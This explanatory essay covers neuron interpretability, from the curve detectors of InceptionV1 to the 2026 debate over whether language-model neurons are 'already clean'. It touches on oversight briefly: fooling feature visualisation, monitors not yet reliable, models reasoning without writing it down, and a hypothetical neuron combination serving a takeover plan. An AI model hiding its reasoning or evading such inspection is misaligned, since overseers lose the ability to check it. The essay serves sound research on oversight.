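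Most researchers accept that the first layer of an image network detects edges, but many doubt that single neurons deeper in the network detect ears or faces. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) chose to examine curves in *Zoom In* because they fall between these two cases. The paper gives seven arguments that a family of neurons in InceptionV1 detects curves, based on feature visualisation, photographs from the dataset, drawn curves, rotated photographs, the incoming weights, the neurons that use the output, and a copy with weights set by hand.

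### Building the picture that excites a neuron most

Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, trace feature visualisation to Dumitru Erhan in 2009 and give a formula for the image it builds:

x* = argmax h(θ, x), over all pictures x with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h is the neuron's activation, θ stands for the network's fixed weights, and x* is the image that gives the highest activation. The condition fixes the overall size of the pixel values at ρ. Without a limit like this, a program could often keep raising the activation by making the pixels more extreme.

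The one-neuron network for bright bars, h = max(0, −x1 + 2·x2 − x3), shows how the search works when each pixel must stay between 0 and 1. Suppose the program starts from the random picture (0.4, 0.6, 0.5), where h is 0.3. Brightening the middle pixel raises h and brightening either neighbour lowers it, so the program brightens the middle by 0.2 and darkens the others by 0.1. The picture becomes (0.3, 0.8, 0.4) and h rises to 0.9. After five such steps the picture is (0, 1, 0), a bright bar on black, and h is 2, its maximum. Unlike training, this procedure adjusts the picture and keeps the weights fixed.

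In a deep network, this recipe produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that excite the neuron but never occur in photographs. *Feature Visualization* describes several remedies. The program can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift, rotate and rescale the picture slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. It can also use a second network trained to produce realistic images, but then a viewer can't be sure which parts of the result come from the network under study.

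The method usually yields one extreme example, which can mislead. For a neuron in the next layer, the basic search produced an image with two eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. The researchers then generated several images at once, adding a reward for differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, but they all had fur. Photographs that activated the neuron were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. When the researchers ran the same check on the curve detectors, every image still showed curves.

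Olah and colleagues regard this as causal evidence, because the program adds a pattern to the picture only if it raises the activation. It is good evidence that curves excite the neuron, but weaker evidence that nothing else does. For the toy neuron, the search returns only the bar, although the picture (1.0, 0.9, 0.0), whose left pixel is the brightest, also produces an activation of 0.8.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) raised a more general doubt about feature visualisation in *Don't trust your eyes*. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images produced by this method. This let them make the last layer's visualisations show anything they chose, even the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Nobody had tampered with the network in the curve study, but Geirhos and colleagues also found that ordinary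 networks process these images largely along different paths from natural photographs. The case for the curve detectors therefore depends heavily on the other tests.

### Photographs that make the neuron fire

3b:379 fires in only about 11% of cases in the dataset, and strong firing is much rarer. The photographs that excite it most contain curves at the expected orientation, and those that excite it weakly contain flatter, broken or slightly turned curves. Pictures that produce activations near zero mostly contain straight lines or no arc at all. The neuron's weighted sum can be negative, although its activation can't, and the most negative sums came from curves turned by more than 45 degrees.

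Many of the photographs that activate 3b:379 most strongly show clocks, but that alone doesn't establish that it is a clock detector. To check, the group multiplied each activation in the layer below by its weight to 3b:379, which gives that activation's contribution to the sum, and turned the results into an image. The contributions followed the curves in the input image.

Cammarata then labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The images were drawn equally from each band of activation and sorted into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and opposing curves. The labels matched the activations well, but after hundreds of curves Cammarata began to see afterimages and could not tell faint curves from illusions. The contribution images showed curves that the labelling had missed.

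Equal sampling does not show how rare strong activations are. Weak activations are so much more common that most images labelled as curves may well be ones for which the neuron fires weakly or not at all. The researchers attributed this partly to labelling errors, which matter a great deal when clear curves are rare. They preferred to measure how much each type of image contributes to the neuron's expected activation, its average output over the dataset. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of 1,000 cases the neuron has an activation of 0 in 890 cases, 10 in 100 cases and 200 in the other 10. Those ten strong cases are 1% of the total but supply 2,000 of the 3,000 units of activation.

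By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the activation of 3b:379. The group considers this consistent with a curve detector and attributes the rest to labelling errors and noisy images that make the neuron misfire. The contribution images support that explanation for some pictures, but nobody relabelled the whole set, and one of the people proposing the hypothesis did the sorting. Taken alone, 55% is a modest figure. Curves are the largest part of what drives this neuron, but much of its activation could come from something else.

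### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

Photographs don't come with measurements of their curves, so the researchers drew curves of known orientation and radius and recorded the neuron's activation for each, a method borrowed from studies of vision in animals. The best drawings raised the activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset, far more than a typical photograph does. Colour and filling made little difference. The neuron responded to a wide range of radii and partially to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations, since a straight edge is in effect a curve with an infinite radius.

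A neuron that responded to any shape with the right orientation might also pass this test, so the researchers drew sharp angles too. These excited the neuron most when their corners pointed the same way as its preferred curve. The activation grew as the researchers rounded the angles step by step into arcs, which is roughly what one would expect if the neuron responds to curves and responds to an angle as a rough approximation of one.

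The group rotated photographs that activated one curve detector. The activation fell off smoothly on both sides of the detector's preferred angle, and as one detector stopped firing, another started. A plot of activation against angle is called a tuning curve, and the tuning curves of the ten neurons together cover nearly the whole circle. The coverage is uneven, with two large gaps at the top of the plot and smaller ones at the bottom. Neurons that respond to curves at two different orientations help fill these gaps.

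### Reading the weights as a curve

The tests so far treat the neuron as a sealed box with a picture going in and a number coming out. The remaining three arguments use the network's weights. Curve detectors in mixed3b receive most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the layer below. For each pair of neurons there is a block of 5 × 5 weights, one for each position in a small square of the lower neuron's activation grid. Here is an invented block that links a simple detector of arches to a larger one at the same orientation:

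| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Row 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Row 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The large positive weights form an arch. If a photograph contains an arch of this size, the simple detector fires at each point along it. If its activation is 1 at those five positions and 0 elsewhere, the block adds 2 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 11 to the larger detector's sum. A straight horizontal edge along row 2 excites the simple detector only weakly. If its activation is 0.4 at each position in that row, the block adds 0.4 × 7 = 2.8.

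A separate block links the larger detector to the simple detector of the opposite orientation, with negative weights along the arch. Suppose these weights are all −2, and the photograph contains a U-shaped curve that meets the arch's path at two positions. The sum then falls by 4, and if nothing else contributes, the larger detector outputs zero. Olah and colleagues report that the real blocks have this structure. Small curves in similar orientations add to the sum all along the path, and those in opposing orientations subtract from it. From one curve detector to the next, the pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation.

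These pictures of the weights simplify the network slightly. InceptionV1 computes the connection in two stages, with a step in between that sets negative values to zero. The group multiplied the weights of the two stages together and ignored that step.

If 3b:379 detects curves, the neurons that use its output should respond to things that contain curves. In the next layer, these neurons respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, and they combine the curve detectors as expected. This argument depends on understanding those later neurons correctly, which can be hard. One of them, 4a:406, seemed to detect upward curves, with odd side responses at two other angles, until photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant.

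As a last argument, the group built curve detectors without training. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 conference talk by Olah, describes a short Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, following the group's account of how the detectors work. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared these handmade neurons with InceptionV1's on drawn curves and found that they approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. So the method the group read from the weights is enough to detect curves. The experiment can't show that the trained network does nothing more, because the handmade version contains only what the group thought it understood.

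The account can also be tested by changing the weights, since someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the result. In an example from Olah's talk, the group removed a neuron for right-facing heads and necks from a later layer, and the network then misclassified animals that face right.

### What stayed unexplained

Olah and colleagues found nothing in the weights that suggested a second cause of firing, but they did not know what many of the smaller weights do. They also accept that the seven arguments can't exclude a second type of stimulus that excites the neuron. Any such stimulus would have to be rare or have a weaker effect than curves.

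Barely perceptible changes in the angle or radius of a drawn curve could shift the neuron's activation by several standard deviations. The researchers varied only these two properties, and they suspected that a search over all the pixels would find larger shifts. "Responds to curves at this orientation" therefore describes the neuron's average behaviour well but does not reliably predict its response to a single picture.

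Curve detectors are also slightly excited by short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The spokes of wheels and the marks on clock faces might explain this, or the effect might help to detect fur, or it might be a by-product of how training built the circuit. The group did not favour any of these explanations.

Later work casts doubt on whether the ten neurons are the right units to count. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the first network's activations using a few features at a time from a large dictionary, and each feature can be spread over many neurons. Gorton found features that matched the known curve detectors and others that filled gaps between them. A neuron that responds to curves at two orientations split mainly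 into two features, one for each curve, although a weaker feature that responds to both remained.

In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, argued that both the neurons and Gorton's features are fragments of one continuous structure. Their version of the autoencoder uses blocks of directions that switch on together, and a single block responded to curves at every angle. As a drawn curve turns through a full circle, the block's activations trace a closed loop. They split this loop into parts that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per turn. The first three account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation. The part that repeats every half turn would explain why some curve detectors in earlier layers also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way.

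In this interpretation, 3b:379 still responds to curves, but it is one slice of a feature that represents the angle of any curve. Enough repeating parts can describe any loop, so the decomposition alone is weak evidence for this interpretation. Fel and colleagues compared the decomposition with a random baseline and found that the real one was far more concentrated in the first three parts.

The curve detector family also seems to be common across networks. Olah and colleagues found these detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, although they call this evidence anecdotal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that a vision transformer, which has a very different design, also builds curve detectors from line detectors.

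Olah and colleagues also describe a family of neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, a property nobody had thought to look for. These neurons puzzled them at first, but the pattern often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background, and the same seven tests work on these neurons. This is some evidence against the idea that networks are hard to explain mainly because their features have no human equivalent, at least in the early layers.

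### Months of work on ten neurons

The group expected to study the curve family in a week, but it took months. Ten neurons are a thousandth of the network, so even at one month per ten neurons, studying all of InceptionV1 would take more than 80 years. The researchers respond that this estimate is for a complete study, and that feature visualisation and a few photographs usually reveal a family's main function at a glance. In the 2020 talk, Olah said that the group understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage of the early layers. The depth of understanding varied, because many neurons had received only a few minutes' attention. Olah also said that no human being understands any non-trivial neural network.

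A complete account of the curve detectors would not give the rule InceptionV1 uses to classify an image. Their output passes through many more layers, which combine it with colour, texture and other shapes before the network scores the 1,000 classes. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that claims about such small parts are much narrower than claims about a model's behaviour, but hope to build a broader understanding from many of them. An overseer could fully understand curve detector 3b:379 and still not know whether the network relies on a shortcut, such as the smooth strips at the edges that raised another network's aeroplane scores.

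### Labelling neurons in bulk

Some researchers had already tried to avoid this work by automating the labelling. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled photographs in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each neuron, their program enlarged the activation grid to the size of the photograph and marked the regions where activation was in the neuron's top 0.5%. It then scored the neuron against each concept by dividing the area where the two overlapped by the area that either covered, with both areas summed over the whole dataset. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this threshold as surprisingly low. For example, if a neuron marks 100 pixels and a cat covers 100 pixels,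 an overlap of 8 pixels gives 8/192, or about 0.042, and the neuron counts as a cat detector. Even the best examples that Bau and colleagues displayed scored no more than 0.30, and the method does not test what a neuron does in the network.

The labels were least reliable in the early layers, where curve detectors are found. For AlexNet, human raters accepted 37% of the labels in the lowest layer and 71% in the highest, compared with 82% and 91% for labels written by people. Bau and colleagues attribute the low figure to a shortage of suitable concepts for simple patterns. Olah's group compared its notes on mixed3b with the program's labels and found that the program had weakly matched many apparent curve detectors to objects that a layer so near the input could hardly detect. It had labelled another neuron a cat detector, though the neuron seemed to respond to left-pointing whiskers.

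An experiment by Bau and colleagues gives a reason to label single neurons. They replaced the 256 neurons of one AlexNet layer with random mixtures of the same neurons, which carry the same information. The number of distinct concepts that the program could match fell by 80%. Training had therefore aligned many recognisable features with individual neurons, though not necessarily all of them.

Newer tools dropped the fixed list of concepts. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) describes some that caption the images a neuron responds to or match them against large vocabularies, and one, MAIA, in which a language model chooses its own experiments. In *LINE*'s own method, a language model proposes a label, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the program records how strongly they excite the neuron. The language model then uses the scores to propose a better label, and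 this continues for ten rounds. For one neuron, the label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting". On a standard network trained on ImageNet, pictures of the final label excited the neuron more than comparison pictures 97% of the time, versus 85% to 88% for three earlier methods.

That benchmark suits the method because it grades labels on generated pictures, and the method searches for labels whose generated pictures excite the neuron. Zaigrajew and colleagues also concentrate on the deeper layers and leave simple features such as textures to an appendix. A high score shows that the label is one thing that excites the neuron but gives little information about what else does, so a neuron that responds to both cats and cars could score almost perfectly as a cat detector.

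## The cat-and-car neuron: one unit read in opposite ways

Neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In 2020 Olah and colleagues presented it as a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things, and wrote that it was not detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share. In October 2026 one of those colleagues, Nick Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew that reading in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues that most neurons in modern networks have one main job, and that 4e:55 detects V shapes. If Cammarata is right, an overseer can study a network one neuron at a time, without first separating unrelated features mixed within neurons, as the 2020 reading would require.

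### The evidence for each reading

Olah and colleagues relied mainly on feature visualisation, which for 4e:55 produced the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts. If the neuron responded only to something that cats and cars share, one would expect the image search to produce that and leave out the whiskers. The images are good evidence that each of the three excites the neuron, but weaker evidence that the three have nothing in common, because the search adds whatever raises the activation, and whiskers might add a little to a response that depends mostly on shape. An appendix to *Feature Visualization*, published three years earlier, had noted that many neurons in layer 4e react to multiple concepts, but that these usually still look alike.

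Cammarata's rereading took much less work. In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata describes opening a grid of cat and car pictures he had seen hundreds of times and, for the first time, spending a few seconds considering what one thing they might all show. A cat's face comes to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds pool tables, and reports that the neuron doesn't fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

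Flames and pool tables are neither cats nor cars, so the 2020 description would have had to list them as further unrelated items. How much this proves depends on how the pictures were found, because almost any collection of objects has some property in common, and a person who looks for one in the pictures that most excite a neuron will usually find it. The dobermann is stronger evidence. Foxes and dobermanns both belong to the dog family, but only the fox excites the neuron, which suggests that it responds to shape rather than species, although a fox also looks more like a cat than a dobermann does. The furry legs from the 2020 list are harder to see as a V.

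The methods of the curve study could separate the two readings. A researcher could draw plain Vs at many angles and record how strongly each activates 4e:55. If a plain V activates it about as much as a cat's face does, the shape alone is enough. The researcher could also check the incoming weights. A V detector should get most of its input from detectors of slanted edges and corners, which cats and cars share, whereas a neuron that detects cats and cars separately should get some input from detectors of cat parts and some from detectors of car parts.

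HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they share. Both sides now agree on much of what makes the neuron fire. A later neuron that receives a strong signal from 4e:55 needs other inputs, such as fur or wheel detectors, to distinguish a cat from a car. Cammarata regards this as ordinary generalisation, and counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that each respond to one pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

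### Three features in two neurons

In 2020 the cat-and-car neuron seemed to be one case of a more general pattern. Olah and colleagues had found a neuron in layer mixed4c that detects cars by looking for wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer had no pure car detector, and the network instead spread the car signal across several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and proposed that it happens because it saves neurons.

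An invented example shows how the sharing could work. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to store three features: cat, car and clock. For simplicity, let activations be negative as well as positive, as they can be in many language models. A cat sets the two neurons to (1, 0), a car to (−0.5, 0.87) and a clock to (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows on a plane, these point 120 degrees apart. The next layer has one neuron that detects each feature. Each of these neurons uses its feature's numbers as its weights and outputs zero if its weighted sum is negative.

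| In the picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat reading | Car reading | Clock reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| car | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| clock | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, every reading is correct. The car neuron's sum for a picture of a cat is −0.5, and the cut-off at zero sets it to the correct value of 0. When a cat and a car appear together, both readings drop to half, and when all three features appear, the layer's activity cancels. Researchers call this interference. If each feature appears independently in one picture in a hundred, about 3% of pictures contain at least one feature and about 0.03% contain two or more. Interference then distorts the readings for roughly 1% of the pictures that contain a feature, and in return the network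 stores a third feature without a third neuron.

Sharing neurons among features works better in larger layers. A layer of n neurons can have only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n, as Olah and colleagues note. Packing more features into a small layer raises the risk of confusing them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes two neurons that store five concepts, where "dog" and "heart" occurring together might look like "apple".

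Inspecting the two neurons in the table separately reveals very little. Neuron 1 outputs −0.5 for both cars and clocks. Neuron 2 is positive for cars and negative for clocks, and an output of 0 could mean a cat, an empty picture or all three objects at once. The arrangement is also arbitrary. If someone turned all three directions by the same angle, each neuron would respond to a different mixture, but every reading in the table would stay the same. We therefore could not infer anything about how the network treats two features from the fact that they share a neuron. The weights between such neurons would not help much either. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the connection amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider one by one.

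Polysemantic neurons alone don't prove superposition, however. An Alignment Forum post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, gives three other ways they can arise. In the simplest, a layer of two neurons stores "cat" as (0.6, 0.8) and "car" as (−0.8, 0.6). Both neurons respond to both features, but the two directions are at right angles, so each feature can be read without interference from the other. The neurons are polysemantic because the features don't line up with them, not because the layer holds more features than neurons.

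### What a sparse autoencoder recovers, and what it loses

If features do lie along hidden directions, the remedy is to find the directions. Researchers use sparse autoencoders for this, as Gorton did on InceptionV1's early layers. The autoencoder takes in a layer's activations, x, and computes a list of feature strengths f1, f2 and so on, usually many more of them than the layer has neurons. It then rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

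x̂ = b + f1·d1 + f2·d2 + …

Each d is a direction of length 1, which makes up one entry in the dictionary, and b is a constant. No strength can be negative. Training adjusts the dictionary, and the weights that compute the strengths, to make the following sum as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f1 + f2 + …)

The left-hand term measures how much the rebuilt activations differ from the real ones. The right-hand term penalizes using many entries or using them strongly, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

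The toy layer shows why the penalty helps. A car produces the activations (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary whose entries point along the neurons can rebuild these activations exactly with strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, at a penalty of 1.37λ. A dictionary with one entry each for cat, car and clock rebuilds them with a single strength of 1, at a penalty of λ. Pictures with one feature are by far the most common, so training favours the second dictionary.

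The penalty also distorts the results. If λ is 0.2, the strength that minimizes the loss for the car is 0.9 instead of 1, because the lower penalty outweighs the small reconstruction error. And if the dictionary has room for a fourth entry, training can reduce the loss on pictures that contain both a cat and a car by giving the pair its own direction. An overseer who found "cat with car" in the dictionary might mistake it for a feature of the network, when it came partly from the size of the dictionary.

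In real networks the reconstruction loses much more. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a language model's residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. The model's predictions usually became about as good as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq extrapolated this figure from known relations between training compute and accuracy. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that such relations are hard to pin down but that the point seemed true. This loss comes from a single autoencoder at one layer, and tracing a computation through several layers requires several autoencoders. A person who reads only the features misses whatever the autoencoders fail to reconstruct.

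Researchers accepted this drawback because neurons looked much harder to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 Anthropic study of a small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it, while a typical autoencoder feature scored 12.

### The case that nothing needed untangling

Cammarata now thinks that InceptionV1's neurons were tangled because of ordinary faults in the network's design, and that weak tools made the problem look worse. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Other researchers have since changed the architecture of such networks to help their deep layers learn. Cammarata trained versions with these improvements, keeping the network's size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

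Cammarata also trained the network at sizes that differed by a factor of 300. If networks combine unrelated features when they have too few neurons, the smallest versions should contain the worst mixtures. Cammarata reports that they instead contained coarser concepts. One neuron in a small version covers many kinds of car, and a larger version divides those kinds among several neurons. This is better evidence than the V shape, because the two hypotheses predict different results and the test did not depend on finding a clever description for one neuron. But it comes from only one family of image classifiers. Neurons in the last layer also feed the class scores almost directly, so they might resemble the named classes more than neurons in the middle layers do.

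The essay also casts doubt on the 2020 car circuit. If the network had stored its car signal among dog neurons, some later neuron should combine those neurons to recover the signal. Cammarata writes that none does, which anyone can check because InceptionV1's weights are public. Cammarata adds that this circuit was the only example the group showed, and that Cammarata never saw another and knows of no other published example.

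On this account, the rest is mostly a pattern that Cammarata calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron's response spreads from its original feature to related ones. In a language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. In another model, a neuron fired mostly on "pr" but also on strings of apparently random characters in web addresses. The strings were encoded text that contained "pr" words once decoded. That example is harder to explain as wishful labelling, because decoding the strings could have shown that the "pr" label was wrong.

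The essay's main figure for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron in such a model can output positive or negative values, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on the definitions used. If an auditor includes weak activations, a neuron for the *Titanic* also covers voyages in general and steam engines. Cammarata examined some small samples more closely, counting only strong activations, and found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He advises readers to treat any single score as a rough indication.

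These figures contrast sharply with those from the automated labelling project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, which in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That comparison overstates the improvement because, as thezvi remarks, the models and criteria differ. A fairer comparison uses the older project's model, GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of them. Sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so most of the change from 1.7% must come from better tools or a looser standard, but the percentages don't show how much comes from each.

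### Switching off nine-tenths of the activity

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November 2026. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. All five authors, including Cammarata, work at Goodfire, so the paper is a fuller version of the same case and not an independent check.

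They first tested how much of the neurons' activity matters by setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the experts to zero on every token. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by 2.9%. If a network depends mostly on its strongest activations, an analyst can ignore the weak ones, which are also the hardest to describe. But a small average rise over ordinary text can hide a large effect on a few unusual passages, which may be the ones an overseer cares about.

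They then sorted each neuron's strong activations by role, based on which earlier neurons caused them and which later ones used them. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given only a description, a second model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations guessed from its description, they reversed 73% of the recoverable damage, though only in the range where the neuron fires strongly. The descriptions could also be used to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

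The 95% figure overstates how well a description would work as an alarm. Random text is an easy comparison, since most passages have little to do with, say, Colorado. Strong firing is also rare. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on 10 passages in 1,000 and its description is right 95% of the time, both on those passages and on the rest. The description will catch nine or ten of the real cases and raise about 50 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six will be correct. The 73% figure is more informative because it reflects how strongly the neuron fires on each token and how that affects the model. It leaves about a quarter of the recoverable effect unexplained.

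Two groups outside Goodfire reached compatible results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and used neurons to trace which parts of a model cause a given output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. It found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. Shone did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, a Goodfire competitor that had worked on sparse autoencoders for years, which makes the agreement more persuasive.

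Superposition may also be real but occur outside the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects language models to compress features in the residual stream, where the need for space is much greater, rather than in the neurons, where interference would make the computation too noisy. If so, autoencoders were a sensible tool that researchers often applied to the wrong part of the model, and the argument over 4e:55 has little bearing on the rest of the model.

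### Where the critics disagree

Nanda called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He objects that the essay defines a neuron with one meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. His objection is strongest for recursive generalisation, where "do it yourself" is related to "iy" only through the neuron's history during training. If a chain of small steps is enough to make two things one meaning, nearly any mixture can qualify if the chain is long enough. Cammarata's answer, as quoted by thezvi, is that a neuron with two or three meanings counts as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, which the network treats as similar. Researchers can test this by checking whether later neurons use the different meanings in the same way. The companion paper's sorting by role partly does this,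 and the paper acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Nanda also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture, even with good labels on most neurons. In an example Hindustan Times reports, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The label "pointed objects" would not reveal this, because the meaning would lie in the combination. The number of combinations grows far faster than the number of neurons. Ten thousand neurons, as in InceptionV1, form about 50 million pairs.

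inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether the companion paper's sparsity holds up across models. The study took 23 open language models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9%, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. In every family of dense models (those without experts), the share fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3, Google's open family, it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed rose.

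| Family | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The 7.8% that the companion paper kept excludes the shared expert, a sub-network that runs on every token and that Tigges and colleagues did not prune. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert's neurons, the share rose to about 18% under the same rule, or 12% if all the neurons were ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens by kind. inneratom-ai has not checked for this in Goodfire's model and expects that the result may differ there.

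The study's title claims more than its counts support. The counts measure how many neurons take part in each prediction, and a model could need 286,000 neurons per token even if each had a single clear job. The same group plans a separate study of Cammarata's 90%. The counts do cast doubt on the idea that labelling neurons makes a model's behaviour easy to follow, since nobody would read 286,000 labels to understand one token. Cammarata expects larger models to be easier in another respect, because their neurons are narrower and each explanation constrains its neighbours, so understanding speeds up as more neurons are explained. Machines would still have to write the explanations and do most of the reading.

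Doubts about interpretability research as a whole are older than this dispute. Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that researchers in the field were used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. Some of the doubters are founders of the field. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah's remark that a large fraction of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", and reports that Cammarata had earlier left the field feeling pessimistic. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where the benefit can be measured. In an interview that summer with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Nanda argued that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help, as long as other techniques fill the gaps.

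Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar move on 3 December 2026, seven weeks after Cammarata's essay. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts, and now concentrates on work likely to help safety within about 6 to 18 months. Full understanding had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team is in a hurry partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, so a person who reads only what the model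 writes may miss more.

These teams changed course because a neuron-by-neuron map, even if possible, might come too late or be too large to help with the systems companies are running now. Their reason was not that neurons had proved unreadable.

### From a label to a guarantee

Cammarata's work lets an overseer start a search with the network's own neurons, which avoids the errors that an autoencoder introduces. Someone who suspects a shortcut can look for neurons labeled with it, then change those neurons or the pictures and see whether the classification changes. The labels only need to be mostly right, because this experiment can reveal which ones are wrong.

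Checking a rule that forbids the use of something requires evidence of absence, which is much harder to get. If an auditor reads 300 randomly chosen passages on which a neuron fires, and all of them fit its label, the neuron could still fire for some other reason 1% of the time. The sample would miss this about one time in twenty. For a neuron that fires a million times a day, 1% is 10,000 firings a day that the label doesn't explain. Random samples also come from ordinary inputs, and the neuron's second function may appear only on unusual ones. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that, in rare cases, fires for tornadoes.

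A label based on what activates a neuron can also miss how the neuron affects the output. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, that adds the name "John" to the output, both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron fires does not mention "John".

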